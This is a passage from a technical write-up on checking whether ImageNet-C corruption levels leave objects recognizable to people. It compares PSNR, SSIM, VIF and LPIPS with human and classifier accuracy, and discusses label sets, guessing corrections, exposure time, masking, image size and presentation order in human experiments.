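By both SSIM and PSNR, the strongest JPEG compression is closer to the original than the mildest fog. The PSNR gap is about 10 dB, which means the fog has roughly ten times the squared error. Yet both classifiers do far better on the fog. In the second pair, fog and motion blur have the same SSIM and the blur has the higher PSNR, but the classifiers are nearly twice as accurate on the fog.

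PSNR overstates the damage from fog because it penalizes the overall haze heavily, even though the outlines survive. Fog at level 1 changes a typical pixel by about 49 steps out of 255, compared with 15 for JPEG compression at level 5. JPEG compression nearly preserves the average brightness of each small block but discards much of the pattern inside it, which adds little squared error.

SSIM removes part of this problem, but it still penalizes faded contrast. If a corruption keeps a share k of the contrast and changes nothing else, the brightness and structure terms stay at 1 and the contrast term is about 2k / (1 + k²). Applied to the shares of contrast already worked out for fog, this formula predicts the measured SSIM remarkably well:

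| Fog level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast kept | 40% | 33% | 29% | 29% | 25% |
| SSIM predicted from contrast alone | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| SSIM measured | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

The match is partly coincidental, since the calculation leaves out the brightness shift and the texture of the cloud. Still, it suggests that fog lowers SSIM mostly through the contrast term and leaves outlines largely intact. Motion blur also scores 0.47, but it smears fine detail along one direction, which both lowers contrast and weakens the match between the patterns in the clean and blurred images. Stretching the contrast of a foggy picture can recover much of its detail, but no simple adjustment restores detail that blur has averaged away. SSIM comparisons of corruption types are therefore more informative when they report its three terms separately,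 because the product hides this difference.

These comparisons show that the metrics differ from two classifiers, but they don't show how well the metrics match human recognition. The two classifiers' results also aren't independent, since both use the same image encoder from CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures from the web. People might find level 5 JPEG compression easier than these models do, which would put human results closer to the metrics.

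In the human experiments in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, accuracy starts to fall at different amounts of visual change for dissimilar corruption types. But several kinds of noise share an accuracy curve, as do several kinds of blur, so equal VIF may be a reasonable guide to human accuracy within such a family.

### Checks that a metric can support

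Metrics are most useful for comparing severity levels of the same corruption or closely related ones. Within one type, the score should get worse at every level, and very small changes are worth checking. From level 3 to level 4, fog drops only from 12.7 to 12.6 dB and from 0.53 to 0.52 in SSIM, which is consistent with its amount setting staying the same. The first classifier's accuracy still drops from 46% to 40%, so a flat score doesn't prove that two levels are equally hard.

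In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) built 20 corruptions, most of which use the depth of the scene, so that distant objects disappear into fog first and nearby objects blur more when the camera moves. Where a corruption has a direct counterpart in ImageNet-C, such as motion blur, they set each of the five severity levels to give the same average SSIM as the ImageNet-C version. Corruptions without a counterpart stay in a similar SSIM range. They leave changes of viewpoint, object size and natural occlusion out of the five-level scheme because these alter the scene itself.

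Matching one motion blur to another is much safer than matching blur to fog. But it also copies the original spacing of severity levels, so if ImageNet-C's blur levels are harsher than its fog levels, the three-dimensional versions will have the same imbalance.

An average can hide differences even between similar corruptions. Suppose half of a picture is near the camera and half is far away. Depth-dependent fog leaves 67% of the contrast in the near half and 14% in the far half. By the contrast formula above, its average SSIM is about 0.60, the same as for uniform fog that leaves 33% everywhere. Compared with the uniform fog, the depth-dependent fog makes a dog much easier to see in the near half and much harder to see in the far half.

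Image quality metrics can also reveal gaps in the range of visual change that a benchmark covers. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* divides visual change into 40 equal bins and counts a bin as covered if it contains at least 20 images. By this count, ImageNet-C covers 59% of the range for brightness, 44% for Gaussian noise and 33% for motion blur. Almost none of its Gaussian noise images have a visual change below 0.5, so testing mild noise would require settings weaker than level 1.

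Scores are more useful when calculated for each image as well as on average, because the same parameter value can damage different images by quite different amounts. Hu and colleagues point out that brightening makes objects in an already bright picture harder to see but can make those in a dark picture clearer.

All of these checks must use the same code and image files. Wang and colleagues average each 2 × 2 block of pixels before computing SSIM, and Sheikh and Bovik shrink the image by a factor of four. Averaging four pixels halves the standard deviation of independent noise but hardly affects fog. Level 3 noise would then be only slightly stronger than level 1 noise, which has an SSIM of 0.58 in measurements by Zhang, Prasse and colleagues. Level 3 fog has an SSIM of 0.53, so averaging might reverse the ranking of fog and noise.

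File compression also affects PSNR. Gaussian noise at level 1 (a setting of 0.08) should give a PSNR of about 21.9 dB before clipping, but the measured value is 24.5 dB. The light JPEG compression of the official files probably explains much of the gap because it smooths colour noise, though calculating PSNR on grey values would also raise the result.

### Corruptions that move pixels

PSNR, SSIM and VIF compare each place in the degraded picture with the same place in the original, so they fail when a corruption moves parts of the picture. For example, if a pattern of black and white stripes, each 4 pixels wide, shifts sideways by 4 pixels, a person still sees the same stripes. But every black pixel is now white and every white pixel black, so PSNR is 0 dB, the lowest possible value, and SSIM's structure term is −1.

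VIF fails for a related reason. It compares matching neighbourhoods to estimate how much of the original pattern remains, so if the pattern has moved, the estimated gain falls towards zero and the formula treats the displaced detail as noise. Hu and colleagues restrict VIF to changes that resemble a local mix of weakened signal and added Gaussian noise. These changes include ordinary blur, noise and contrast changes but exclude geometric distortion.

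In ImageNet-C, displacement affects pixel-aligned metrics mainly for elastic transformation and zoom blur. Elastic transformation moves parts of the picture much further at level 2 than at level 3, so a pixel-aligned metric would probably rate level 2 as worse, whether or not people found it harder to recognise. Zoom blur averages the picture with progressively enlarged copies of itself. In a copy enlarged by 10%, a point 100 pixels from the centre moves outward by 10 pixels, while the centre stays put. The averaging also removes some detail, but the score can't separate that loss from the displacement.

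LPIPS should handle small movements better, because the deeper layers of a network respond to larger areas of the picture. Zhang, Isola and colleagues also included shifts and warps among the distortions they showed to people, and they note that SSIM was never designed for large geometric distortion. But LPIPS still subtracts the network's responses at matching positions, and its human data come from small patches. A shift of 45 pixels, a fifth of an ImageNet-C picture's width, is far too large for those judgments to cover safely.

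Another option is to undo the movement before calculating the score. The corruption code generates the displacements for elastic transformation, so a researcher could save them, warp the image back and apply SSIM to the result. This would measure the detail lost in resampling, but it would also remove the distortion of the object's shape, which may be what makes the object hard to recognize. For these corruption types, a researcher has to show people the distorted image and ask them to identify the object.

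## Choosing the labels people must give

Before researchers can test whether people recognize a corrupted image, they must decide which answers count as recognizing it. In a noisy photograph of a German shepherd, a viewer may clearly see a dog but be unable to tell the breed. The image is then recognizable if the possible answers are everyday names such as "dog", "cat" and "truck", but not if the viewer has to pick one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which include 118 dog breeds.

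Anyone who can name a dog's breed also knows that it is a dog. Ignoring guesses, accuracy for breeds can't exceed accuracy for "dog" at any corruption strength, and it falls to 50% at a lower strength. As an invented example, accuracy might fall to 50% at a noise standard deviation of 80 for breeds and 150 for "dog". ImageNet-C's level 5 noise, which has a standard deviation of 97, would then be too strong by the breed threshold but acceptable by the "dog" threshold.

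The size of this gap probably depends on the corruption type. In *Object Categorization in Finer Levels Relies More on Higher Spatial Frequencies*, participants had to tell an animal from a car, a bird from another animal, or a duck from a pigeon. When the pictures kept only their coarse pattern of light and dark, roughly what heavy blur leaves, people told animals from cars about as well as before. They did poorly at telling birds from other animals, and worse at telling ducks from pigeons. Different guess rates can't explain these results, because each task had two possible answers. The same trend appeared when the researchers added noise.

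"Bird" is an everyday name, so everyday names need some fine detail too. Experiments have produced different results on how much. According to *Task and Spatial Frequency Modulations of Object Processing*, Collin and McMullen found that everyday naming suffered when only coarse detail remained, while Harel and Bentin found that removing coarse detail harmed it as much as removing fine detail. Still, blur destroys fine detail and fog mostly fades it, so switching from "dog" to "German shepherd" should lower the blur threshold more than the fog threshold. If so, the choice of labels could change which corruption type looks harsher.

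### All 1,000 classes

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, measured how well people do on the full list with clean images. Their five participants, all authors of the paper, trained on 3,000 images and wrote a guide with entries for 431 classes. They could also look at 100 example photographs of any class while they worked. Each then labeled 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, a newer test set that four of the paper's authors had built by closely following ImageNet's original process. These are the results for the validation images:

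| Validation images | Five people | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 91.9–97.3% | 84.2% |
| Without dogs | 94.2–98.7% | 84.9% |
| Inanimate objects only | 97.0–99.1% | 82.5% |

All five people misclassified the same ten images out of the 2,000, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. The main difficulty with animals is telling similar classes apart. Untrained people mostly misclassify objects because they don't know that the right class is on the list, so a good search tool helps a lot.

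These accuracies are a generous upper limit for any corrupted version of the test, because Shankar and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it named anything in the picture that their reviewers had accepted. In the validation set, 18.2% of images have more than one correct label. For example, the only official label for one photograph of a wedding party in front of a fence is "picket fence". Researchers normally score ImageNet-C against only the official label. Models scored a median of 8.9 points higher when Shankar and colleagues accepted every valid label, so people would presumably lose some points under the official scoring. A researcher can avoid this by using the multiple labels for the corrupted images too. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) updates these labels and merges classes that overlap.

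*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports an older, widely quoted human error of 5.1%. One person had this error after training on 500 images, and could give five answers per picture. A second person, who trained on only 100 images, had an error of 12.0%. Allowing five answers makes a test of dog breeds much easier, because an unsure viewer can list five similar breeds.

The main drawback of using all 1,000 classes is the time it takes. Shankar and colleagues' participants took a median of 36 hours to label 2,000 images, or about 65 seconds per image. At that rate, one person would need 135 hours to label 100 images in each of ImageNet-C's 75 conditions. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* used 16 categories and trials of 2.2 seconds, a rate at which the same 7,500 images would take less than five hours.

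*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) gives people a short list of candidate labels for each image because untrained people can't feasibly choose from 1,000 classes. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), five people judged each image against up to eight candidates, answering "yes" or "no" only if they were 95% sure and "maybe" otherwise. Both projects used clean images. With corrupted images, the list itself becomes a clue. If all eight candidates are dogs, the viewer knows the picture shows a dog. When "German shepherd" is the only dog on the list, a vague outline is enough to pick it. Researchers who use candidate lists should therefore publish them along with the thresholds.

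### Sixteen everyday names

People usually name objects at a middle level of detail. They are faster to confirm that a picture shows a dog than that it shows an animal or a beagle, as *A perceptual field test in object experts using gaze-contingent eye tracking* explains. These everyday names are called entry-level categories. Geirhos and colleagues built their test set, 16-class-ImageNet, around them:

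1. They started from the 91 entry-level names in MS COCO, another photograph collection.
2. They linked ImageNet's classes to these names through WordNet, a dictionary database that records which things are kinds of other things. A German shepherd is a kind of dog, so its images go under "dog".
3. They kept 16 unambiguous names with enough images: airplane, bear, bicycle, bird, boat, bottle, car, cat, chair, clock, dog, elephant, keyboard, knife, oven and truck.
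4. They dropped every ImageNet class that didn't belong to one of the 16.

To compare a standard classifier with people, the researchers ignored its probabilities for the dropped classes, added up the rest within each category, and used the category with the highest sum as its answer. Suppose a model assigns 30% to tabby cat, 25% to German shepherd and 20% to another breed of dog. Its most likely class is tabby cat, but its answer under this method is "dog", because the two breeds add up to 45%.

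Adding up the class probabilities favours categories that contain many classes. A model that can't tell the classes apart, and so gives 0.1% to each of the 1,000, would give 11.8% to "dog" (118 classes) and 0.2% to "elephant" (two classes). Averaging within each category would remove this advantage, but it would also divide the probability of a confident "German shepherd" prediction by 118. Neither rule is clearly right, so it's worth checking whether the results depend on the choice. Bias can also have other sources. Under strong noise, one network in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* answered "bottle" almost every time.

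The test set also needs equal numbers of images per category. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so it contains 5,900 images of dogs and 100 of elephants. A person who always answered "dog" would do very well on an unbalanced sample but score 1/16 on a balanced one. Geirhos and colleagues drew 70 to 80 images per category for each experiment.

This task is quick and natural, but its 16 categories cover only about a fifth of ImageNet's training images and leave out food, insects and musical instruments. Geirhos and colleagues deliberately chose unambiguous categories, so the thresholds for these categories are probably higher than those for everyday names in general. They also removed unusually bright and unusually dark photographs, which matters for tests of brightness or contrast.

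### Yes/no questions and free naming

A yes/no question such as "Is there a dog in this picture?" is the quickest task to explain. But it tells viewers what to look for, and the results depend on how willing they are to say yes. A researcher therefore has to include pictures without dogs and subtract the false alarms. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, a study of the dimmest light that mice can see, gives the standard formula, which can be written as:

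recognized share = (hit rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

If one person says yes to 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the others, and a more cautious person says yes to 76% and 4%, both have a recognized share of 75%. The choice of pictures without dogs also matters, because wolves will produce more false alarms than trucks.

The question can also be about the exact label, such as "Is this a German shepherd?" ImageNet's original annotators checked one proposed label at a time in this way. For a corrupted image, a "no" is hard to interpret. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) has this problem with ObjectNet, another image collection, where "wrong label" may partly mean that the annotator couldn't recognize the object. A separate "can't tell" answer would help separate these cases from actual wrong labels.

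With free naming, viewers type whatever they see. They get no hints from a list and rarely guess correctly by luck, so this is the most direct test of whether a picture still shows a recognizable object. The answers are hard to score because someone has to decide whether "puppy", "wolf" and "animal" are correct for a husky. Most people will write "dog" even when they can see the breed, while a dog judge may write "Siberian husky", so free naming measures vocabulary and habit as well as vision. Asking viewers to be as specific as possible reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

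### Correcting for guessing

Accuracies from answer lists of different lengths aren't directly comparable, because short lists produce more lucky guesses. The usual correction assumes that a viewer either recognizes the object and answers correctly, or sees nothing useful and guesses. If r is the share of images recognized and g is the guess rate, then:

accuracy = r + (1 − r) × g

Solving for r gives:

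recognized share = (accuracy − guess rate) / (1 − guess rate)

With 16 options the guess rate is 6.25%, so an accuracy of 50% means that people recognized (50 − 6.25) / 93.75, or 46.7%, of the images. In a balanced two-way task, they would recognize the same 46.7% and guess half of the rest correctly, for an accuracy of 73.3%. For other list lengths, the same images would give:

| Number of options | 2 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 1,000 |
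|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | 73.3% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 46.7% |

A threshold set at a fixed accuracy therefore depends on how many labels people choose from. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to recognizing 50% of the images with two options, but 73.3% with 16. *ASTEROID*, a paper on a depth perception test, has to adjust for this when it compares a four-option test with an older two-option one.

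Replacing the 1 in the denominator with the accuracy on clean images makes the formula account for errors on those images too. *Hard or Mislabeled?* uses an equation of the same form to estimate the share of wrong labels in a dataset from the verdicts of imperfect judges.

### When recognition is partial

The correction's weak point is its assumption that recognition is all or nothing. *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness* calls this a high-threshold model, in which a sharp boundary separates successful processing from none at all. *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers* notes that the usual reasoning behind the correction makes sense for yes/no tasks but not for identification. It applies the correction anyway because this removes the effect of list length from the fitted curve.

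In corrupted photographs, partial recognition must be common. Suppose that in a set of dog pictures, people recognize the dog in 30%, can see only that there is some four-legged animal in another 40%, and see nothing useful in the remaining 30%. Of the 16 categories, four are four-legged animals (bear, cat, dog and elephant), so a viewer who has seen that much guesses correctly a quarter of the time. The measured result now depends on the options:

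| Options | Accuracy | "Recognized share" after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Dog or cat | 65% | 30% |
| All 16 categories | 42% | 38% |
| Dog or truck | 85% | 70% |

All three rows use the same images and viewers. Partial information is useless when the options are similar, but as good as full recognition when they are very different. The corrected figure is best read as the share of images that people could tell apart from the other options on the list they were given.

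Labels that are easy to confuse cause errors even on uncorrupted images. In *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (Ho-Phuoc, 2018), 60 students sorted CIFAR-10's small, clean images into its ten everyday categories with an average accuracy of 93.9%. Six people viewed each of the 10,000 images, and all six chose the wrong category for only 29 of them. Ho-Phuoc attributes these errors mainly to confusion between categories, such as cat and dog or deer and horse, rather than to blur or noise.

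Signal detection theory, the main alternative to the high-threshold model, has no sharp boundary between recognizing a picture and guessing. Each picture gives the viewer some evidence for every option, and the viewer picks the option with the most. In the simplest version, with independent and normally distributed evidence, an accuracy of 50% with 16 options corresponds to about 89% in a two-way task, compared with 73.3% under the high-threshold model. Because the difference is so large, a researcher who needs to convert between tasks should run both on a sample of the same images instead of relying on either formula.

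### Dodge and Karam's dog breeds

Dodge and Karam deliberately chose ten dog breeds that are hard to tell apart: basenji, border collie, Dalmatian, Eskimo dog, German shepherd, golden retriever, miniature poodle, Pekinese, Staffordshire bull terrier and Yorkshire terrier. They applied noise with standard deviations from 40 to 200 and Gaussian blur with standard deviations from 2 to 10 pixels, each at five strengths. They dropped one of their 15 participants, who scored only 8% on clean pictures. People averaged 92.9% on clean pictures, about the same as VGG16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50, and outperformed all three networks on distorted pictures. Dodge and Karam graph the accuracies at each strength but don't list the numbers.

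Telling similar breeds apart requires fine detail, which lowers the threshold compared with a test that asks only for "dog". But the participants knew that every picture showed one of ten breeds, so a few dark spots might be enough for them to answer "Dalmatian" even if nobody could have found a dog in the picture without that hint. This likely makes the threshold higher than it would be with all 1,000 classes. The need for fine detail may also help explain why human accuracy fell faster under blur than under noise, a difference that might be smaller with everyday names.

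The order of the pictures complicates the correction for guessing. Participants saw each picture at its strongest distortion first. If they got it right, Dodge and Karam counted all the weaker versions as correct too. If not, they saw a weaker version later. This order prevents people from relying on their memory of a clearer version, but it raises the chance of being counted correct by luck at each weaker level. A person who guesses independently each time has a 10% chance of being counted correct at the strongest level, 19% at the next, and 41% at the mildest. The usual guess rate of 1/10 is therefore correct only at the strongest level.

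*Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (Dodge and Karam, 2017), a companion study, used eight easy categories, such as butterfly, elephant and flamingo, with the same maximum noise and blur. Eight people scored 99.3% on clean pictures despite seeing each for only a tenth of a second. They again did far better than networks trained on clean images. Networks trained on distorted images nearly matched people except at the strongest distortions, whereas with dog breeds a large gap had remained even after such training. Easier labels may explain part of the change, since Dodge and Karam note that colour alone might identify some of these animals. The shorter viewing time probably also held people back, so comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of the labels. A journal article, *Human and DNN Classification Performance on Images With Quality Distortions*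 (2019), followed.

### Matching the labels to the claim

The right answer list depends on what the researcher wants to say about the benchmark.

| Claim about a severity level | Answers for people | Scoring for models |
|---|---|---|
| People can still tell what kind of object it is | Entry-level names | Pool the outputs into the same names |
| The ImageNet label can still be determined | All 1,000 classes with trained people, or candidate lists with close alternatives | 1,000 classes, accepting every valid label |
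| People can still notice that the object is there | Yes/no, including pictures without the object | Present or absent |

The easiest mistake to make is to measure people on 16 categories and then use the result to interpret a model's 1,000-class score. Suppose that at level 5 people can name the everyday category in 90% of images, trained people can name the exact class in 60%, and a model misclassifies 55% on the 1,000-class test. If an image counts as unreadable when people can't name its everyday category, 10% of the images are unreadable, so at least 45 percentage points of the model's error come from readable images. If it counts as unreadable when trained people can't name its exact class, 40% are unreadable, and that minimum drops to 15 points.

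Most researchers won't be able to afford to test trained people on 1,000 classes in all 75 conditions. A workable plan is to test everyday names in every condition and exact classes in a few, including level 5 of at least one blur, one noise and one weather corruption. The exact-class results should list dogs, other animals and objects separately, as Shankar and colleagues recommend for models. People reach about 99% accuracy on clean images of objects, so a drop on corrupted ones is much easier to attribute to the corruption than a drop on dog breeds.

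## Choosing how long and how the images are shown

After fixing the list of answers, researchers have to decide how people will see the images. Each choice can move the recognition threshold, and a higher threshold means that people can recognize images under stronger corruption. The right choices depend on what the threshold is for. To compare people with a neural network, researchers try to put both under similar conditions, which often means showing people each image for about a fifth of a second. To test label preservation, researchers need to know whether a careful viewer can still tell what the image shows, so people should be able to look for as long as they like.

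A recognition threshold measured from brief glimpses overstates how many images the corruption makes unrecognizable. In a hypothetical example, people choosing from 16 categories correctly label 55% of images with level 5 noise after a glimpse and 85% with unlimited time. After correction for guessing, the recognition rates are 52% and 84%. Based on the glimpse alone, 48% of the images would count as unrecognizable, but people can recognize two-thirds of those with unlimited time.

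### Exposure time

Longer exposure raises the threshold by an amount that depends on the picture. People need very little time to recognize ordinary pictures. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) tested exposures from 25 milliseconds (ms) to 2 seconds, and people already did well at 100 ms.

Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, measured how long people need to see each picture to recognize the object in it. They took 4,771 photographs from ImageNet and ObjectNet, added no corruption, and cropped each one around its object. People saw a picture for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 ms, or for 10 seconds, and then chose the object's name from 50 options with no time limit. Seven people saw each picture at each exposure. A picture's minimum viewing time is the shortest exposure at which more than half of them named the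 object correctly.

Most pictures were easy. On the harder ones, accuracy fell steeply as the exposure got shorter, but people in the laboratory were nearly perfect on even the hardest pictures when they had 10 seconds. The team had already removed some pictures as unrecognizable or mislabeled, which slightly inflated this accuracy. Still, the result shows that failing to name an object in a quarter of a second is poor evidence that the object can't be recognized.

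Strong corruption makes pictures harder to recognize, so it probably also makes recognition slower. Some support comes from minimal images, which are crops that become unrecognizable if cut any smaller, such as a patch of an airplane showing only the cockpit and a wheel. *What takes the brain so long* (2020) reports that recognition of such images keeps developing for up to seconds of viewing. If corrupted photographs behave the same way, brief viewing reduces accuracy more at higher severities, and subtracting people's errors on clean pictures won't correct for this.

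Brief viewing can also make a model look better than it is. Mayo and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on their 50 categories. It misclassified 5.6% of the ImageNet pictures that people recognized at 17 ms, but 35.3% of those they needed 10 seconds to recognize. A researcher who discarded every picture that people miss at a glance would also discard many of the model's real mistakes.

### The backward mask

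The brain keeps processing a picture after it leaves the screen. A backward mask, a pattern shown immediately afterwards, cuts this processing short and so lowers the threshold. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos and colleagues showed each picture for 200 ms, followed by a noise mask for 200 ms. They chose this design because the networks they tested process a picture in a single forward pass, while the brain also has many feedback connections. The mask limits the influence of that feedback as far as this kind of experiment can.

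Studies use different masks. Mayo and colleagues scrambled the picture itself so that the object disappeared but the mix of coarse and fine detail stayed the same. Geirhos and colleagues used full-contrast noise. A full-contrast mask may be more disruptive after a faded picture than after a noisy one, which would also affect the comparison between corruption types.

In Dodge and Karam's short-exposure study, participants could first look through 200 clean example photographs, 25 for each category. In the test they saw a cross for 500 ms, the picture for 100 ms, the cross again for 500 ms, and then the list of categories, with no noise mask. The study used 80 photographs for blur and 80 for noise, each at five strengths. Because people did better than the networks on distorted pictures, Dodge and Karam conclude that human vision is more efficient at using the "gist" of a picture.

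An exposure of 100 ms rules out eye movements, but without a mask the brain can keep processing the picture after it disappears. This makes the study weaker evidence about a single forward pass than the short exposure suggests. The study also had no group with more viewing time, so we can't tell how many errors on distorted pictures came from the short exposure and how many from the distortion.

### The argument over brief viewing

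Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what a person or system knows, from performance, which is what it does on a particular test. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to neural networks. Babies may drop their toys because of poor motor control rather than ignorance of gravity. They stare longer, as if surprised, when psychologists show them an object floating without support. A fair comparison of humans and machines has to allow for such limits on performance.

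Firestone suggests giving people the same limits as the machine, for example by showing them images only briefly. Brief exposure restricts people largely to fast, early vision, which may be closer to what a feedforward network does. It might even lead them to make the network's mistakes, such as calling a certain teapot a golf ball. It also makes a human advantage more convincing, because people who beat a network after seeing an image for 200 ms can't have done so by taking a long second look.

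For label preservation, the same distinction counts against brief viewing, because the short exposure itself limits performance. A person who misses a dog in 200 ms may well find it in two seconds. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* reports that the networks did better than people on clean pictures, but Geirhos and colleagues expect that people with enough training and unlimited time would match them, since people supplied the labels in the first place. Under brief viewing, participants correctly named only 77.5% of the clean colour photographs of cats, which does not mean that the rest had lost their labels.

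The argument for showing images briefly also applies only to networks that process an image in one pass. A model that can re-examine an image should be compared with a person who can do the same.

Unlimited time also has a drawback, because people who are forced to choose a label can pick the right one without recognizing the object. Firestone describes an experiment in which people saw seemingly meaningless patterns that networks confidently label as, for example, a crossword puzzle. When people had to choose from the network's labels, they agreed with it more often than chance. They were picking the best match on the list, and people may do the same with a heavily corrupted photograph. Asking how confident they are, or whether they can see the object at all, helps to identify these answers.

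### Picture size and viewing distance

How large a picture looks depends on its width and on how far away the viewer is. Researchers express this as a visual angle:

visual angle = 2 × arctan(width / (2 × distance))

Geirhos and colleagues kept people 123 cm from the screen with a chin rest, so their 256-pixel pictures spanned 3 degrees of visual angle. At 60 cm, the same pictures would span about 6 degrees. Mayo and colleagues used pictures that spanned 8 degrees, and those in *Humans and deep networks largely agree on which kinds of variation* (2016) spanned about 10 × 11 degrees.

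A person with normal eyesight can make out details as small as about one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree. When a picture 256 pixels wide spans 3 degrees, each pixel covers only 0.7 arcminutes, so the eye averages neighbouring pixels a little. This weakens pixel noise and probably raises the noise threshold slightly compared with a larger display.

Blur and distance both remove fine detail. *Object identification in preschool children and adults* (Bernstein, Loftus and Meltzoff, 2005) describes each of its 30 blur levels by the viewing distance at which a sharp picture would lose the same detail. Blur therefore matters only if the viewer could have seen the missing detail in the sharp picture. ImageNet-C's mildest defocus disc is 7 pixels wide. In a picture that spans 8 degrees, the disc covers 15 arcminutes and the blur is obvious. In a picture that spans half a degree, it covers less than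 one arcminute, and the blurred and clean versions look the same.

Pixelated images, such as blocky portraits, can be easier to recognize from across a room. The blocks have sharp edges that aren't part of the object and make the coarse pattern underneath harder to see. Distance softens these edges but leaves the coarse pattern. At level 5, each block covers 8.6 arcminutes in an 8-degree picture and 3.2 in a 3-degree one, so people might do better with the smaller picture. But the benefit is hard to predict. Uttal, Baruch and Allen (1995), in *Combining image degradations in a recognition task*, combined block averaging, blur and random dots, and found more complicated effects than simple demonstrations had suggested.

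When people are compared with a network, the images should be fairly small and have a fixed size. Human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, so a large image shown for 200 ms is partly blurred for the viewer but not for the network. When the test is whether a corrupted image keeps its label, a 224-pixel image should span at least 4 degrees of visual angle so that each pixel is large enough to see, and viewers should be free to move closer or further away.

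### Screen, practice and feedback

A poor screen or a bright room lowers the threshold most for corruptions that fade the picture. Light reflected off the screen halves the picture's contrast if it is as bright as the picture's average. At level 5 contrast reduction, which leaves only 5% of the original contrast, that loss could easily determine whether people see the object. Geirhos and colleagues worked in a dark room and set the background to the average grey of their pictures, because people's eyes adapt to the brightness of the display.

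Practice usually raises the threshold. Participants in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* practised for about ten minutes, with a beep and the correct category highlighted after each mistake. During the main test they saw only their average score after each block. Feedback on every picture during the test would probably raise accuracy further, but it could also teach people shortcuts, such as answering "elephant" when they see a large grey smear, and a correct answer reached that way is poor evidence that the elephant is visible.

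Geirhos and colleagues also note that they may have underestimated human accuracy by mixing noise levels at random, since people tend to do better when every trial in a block has the same level. A deadline can also lower measured accuracy. Participants had 1.5 seconds to click, and in the later study the researchers counted the 1.9% of trials without an answer as errors.

### Laboratory or online participants

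Online studies can recruit thousands of people, but researchers have little control over participants' screens, viewing distance or attention. Mayo and colleagues tested 2,647 people online and then showed 200 of the same pictures to 12 people in a laboratory. With 10 seconds to look, the laboratory group got nearly 100% right, about 10 points more than the online group. At 17 ms, it was only about half as accurate as the online group. The two groups did not differ significantly at the exposures in between.

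Mayo and colleagues attribute the gap at 10 seconds to distraction at home, and the gap at 17 ms to slow monitors that leave a picture up for about twice as long as intended. An extra 17 ms matters much less at an exposure of 200 ms, so online testing is workable for comparisons with networks. The loss at 10 seconds is more serious when testing whether pictures keep their labels, because inattention on a tenth of the trials looks the same as a tenth of the pictures losing their labels. Mixing in clean pictures measures this loss.

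Researchers can control image size in online studies by measuring each participant's screen and viewing distance. Participants in the online study adjusted an image of a credit card until it matched a real one, which gave the size of their screen's pixels. A test of where a dot disappeared into their blind spot then gave their distance from the screen.

### What the viewer has already seen

In 1964, the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter showed people colour slides that slowly came into focus. They stopped each slide at a fixed point, while it was still blurred, and asked what it showed. Rohrlich, Huang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Object Recognition's Garden Path* that people who had started with a blurrier view were less likely to recognize the same final picture. In another of Bruner and Potter's experiments, people who watched pictures sharpen were far worse at recognizing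 them than people who watched them blur.

Rohrlich and colleagues think that a blurry first view leads people to group shapes wrongly, and that this grouping then persists. In one older study, people merged a black puppy with the shadow beneath it and guessed a bull, a hog or a grand piano. In Rohrlich and colleagues' experiments with blurred drawings, the effect lasted up to 105 seconds, even when people looked at other pictures in between. It was weaker for drawings made of coarse blocks and not significant for drawings with pieces missing. Asking people not to guess early probably wouldn't help, because they got the next version right 44% of the time after a wrong guess and 43% after no guess.

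This delay is a problem for both of Dodge and Karam's studies, because anyone who failed on the most distorted version then saw the picture get clearer step by step. Rohrlich and colleagues found the delay even when images were shown for 100 ms, but not when a mask followed. Dodge and Karam used no mask, so their blur thresholds may be too low, although the extra chances to guess correctly raise them. The noise thresholds may also be too low, since Bernstein and colleagues found a similar delay when they replaced pixels with random greys.

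Seeing the clean picture first biases people in the opposite direction. Most people can't at first find the Dalmatian in a well-known image of black and white patches, but once they have found it, they can hardly stop seeing it. Bernstein and colleagues asked people to say when they could no longer see an object as it faded. Children claimed to still see it after it had faded past the point where they could identify a similar object as it emerged. The 12 adults showed no such difference, but several said they had tried to answer as if they didn't know what the object was. Relying on every participant to make that correction accurately would be risky.

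A designer who sets noise levels by eye on a photograph of a frog already knows that it shows a frog, and so does a reader who sees all five levels side by side. Both may find level 5 easier to recognize than someone who sees only that image would.

No order of presentation avoids these biases, because a clearer view helps with later versions and a more corrupted view can interfere with them. Random order only mixes the two biases. Each person should therefore see each photograph only once, with one corruption type at one level, while other people see it in the other conditions. For one photograph, collecting ten answers per condition requires 750 people across all 75 conditions of ImageNet-C, or 150 if only level 5 is tested. The same people can judge many photographs.

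The table gives suitable conditions for each purpose.

| Choice | Comparison with a single-pass network | Test of label preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | About 200 ms | Unlimited |
| Backward mask | Immediately after the picture | None |
| Time to answer | A short limit is acceptable | Unlimited |
| Picture size | Fixed, about 3 degrees | At least 4 degrees, and viewers can move |
| Screen and room | Calibrated screen, dark room | Calibrated screen, no reflections |
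| Practice | On other photographs, with feedback | On other photographs, with feedback |
| Feedback in the main test | Average score only | Average score only |
| Participants | Laboratory, or online with checks on timing and size | Laboratory, or online with clean pictures mixed in |
| Views of each photograph | One per person | One per person |

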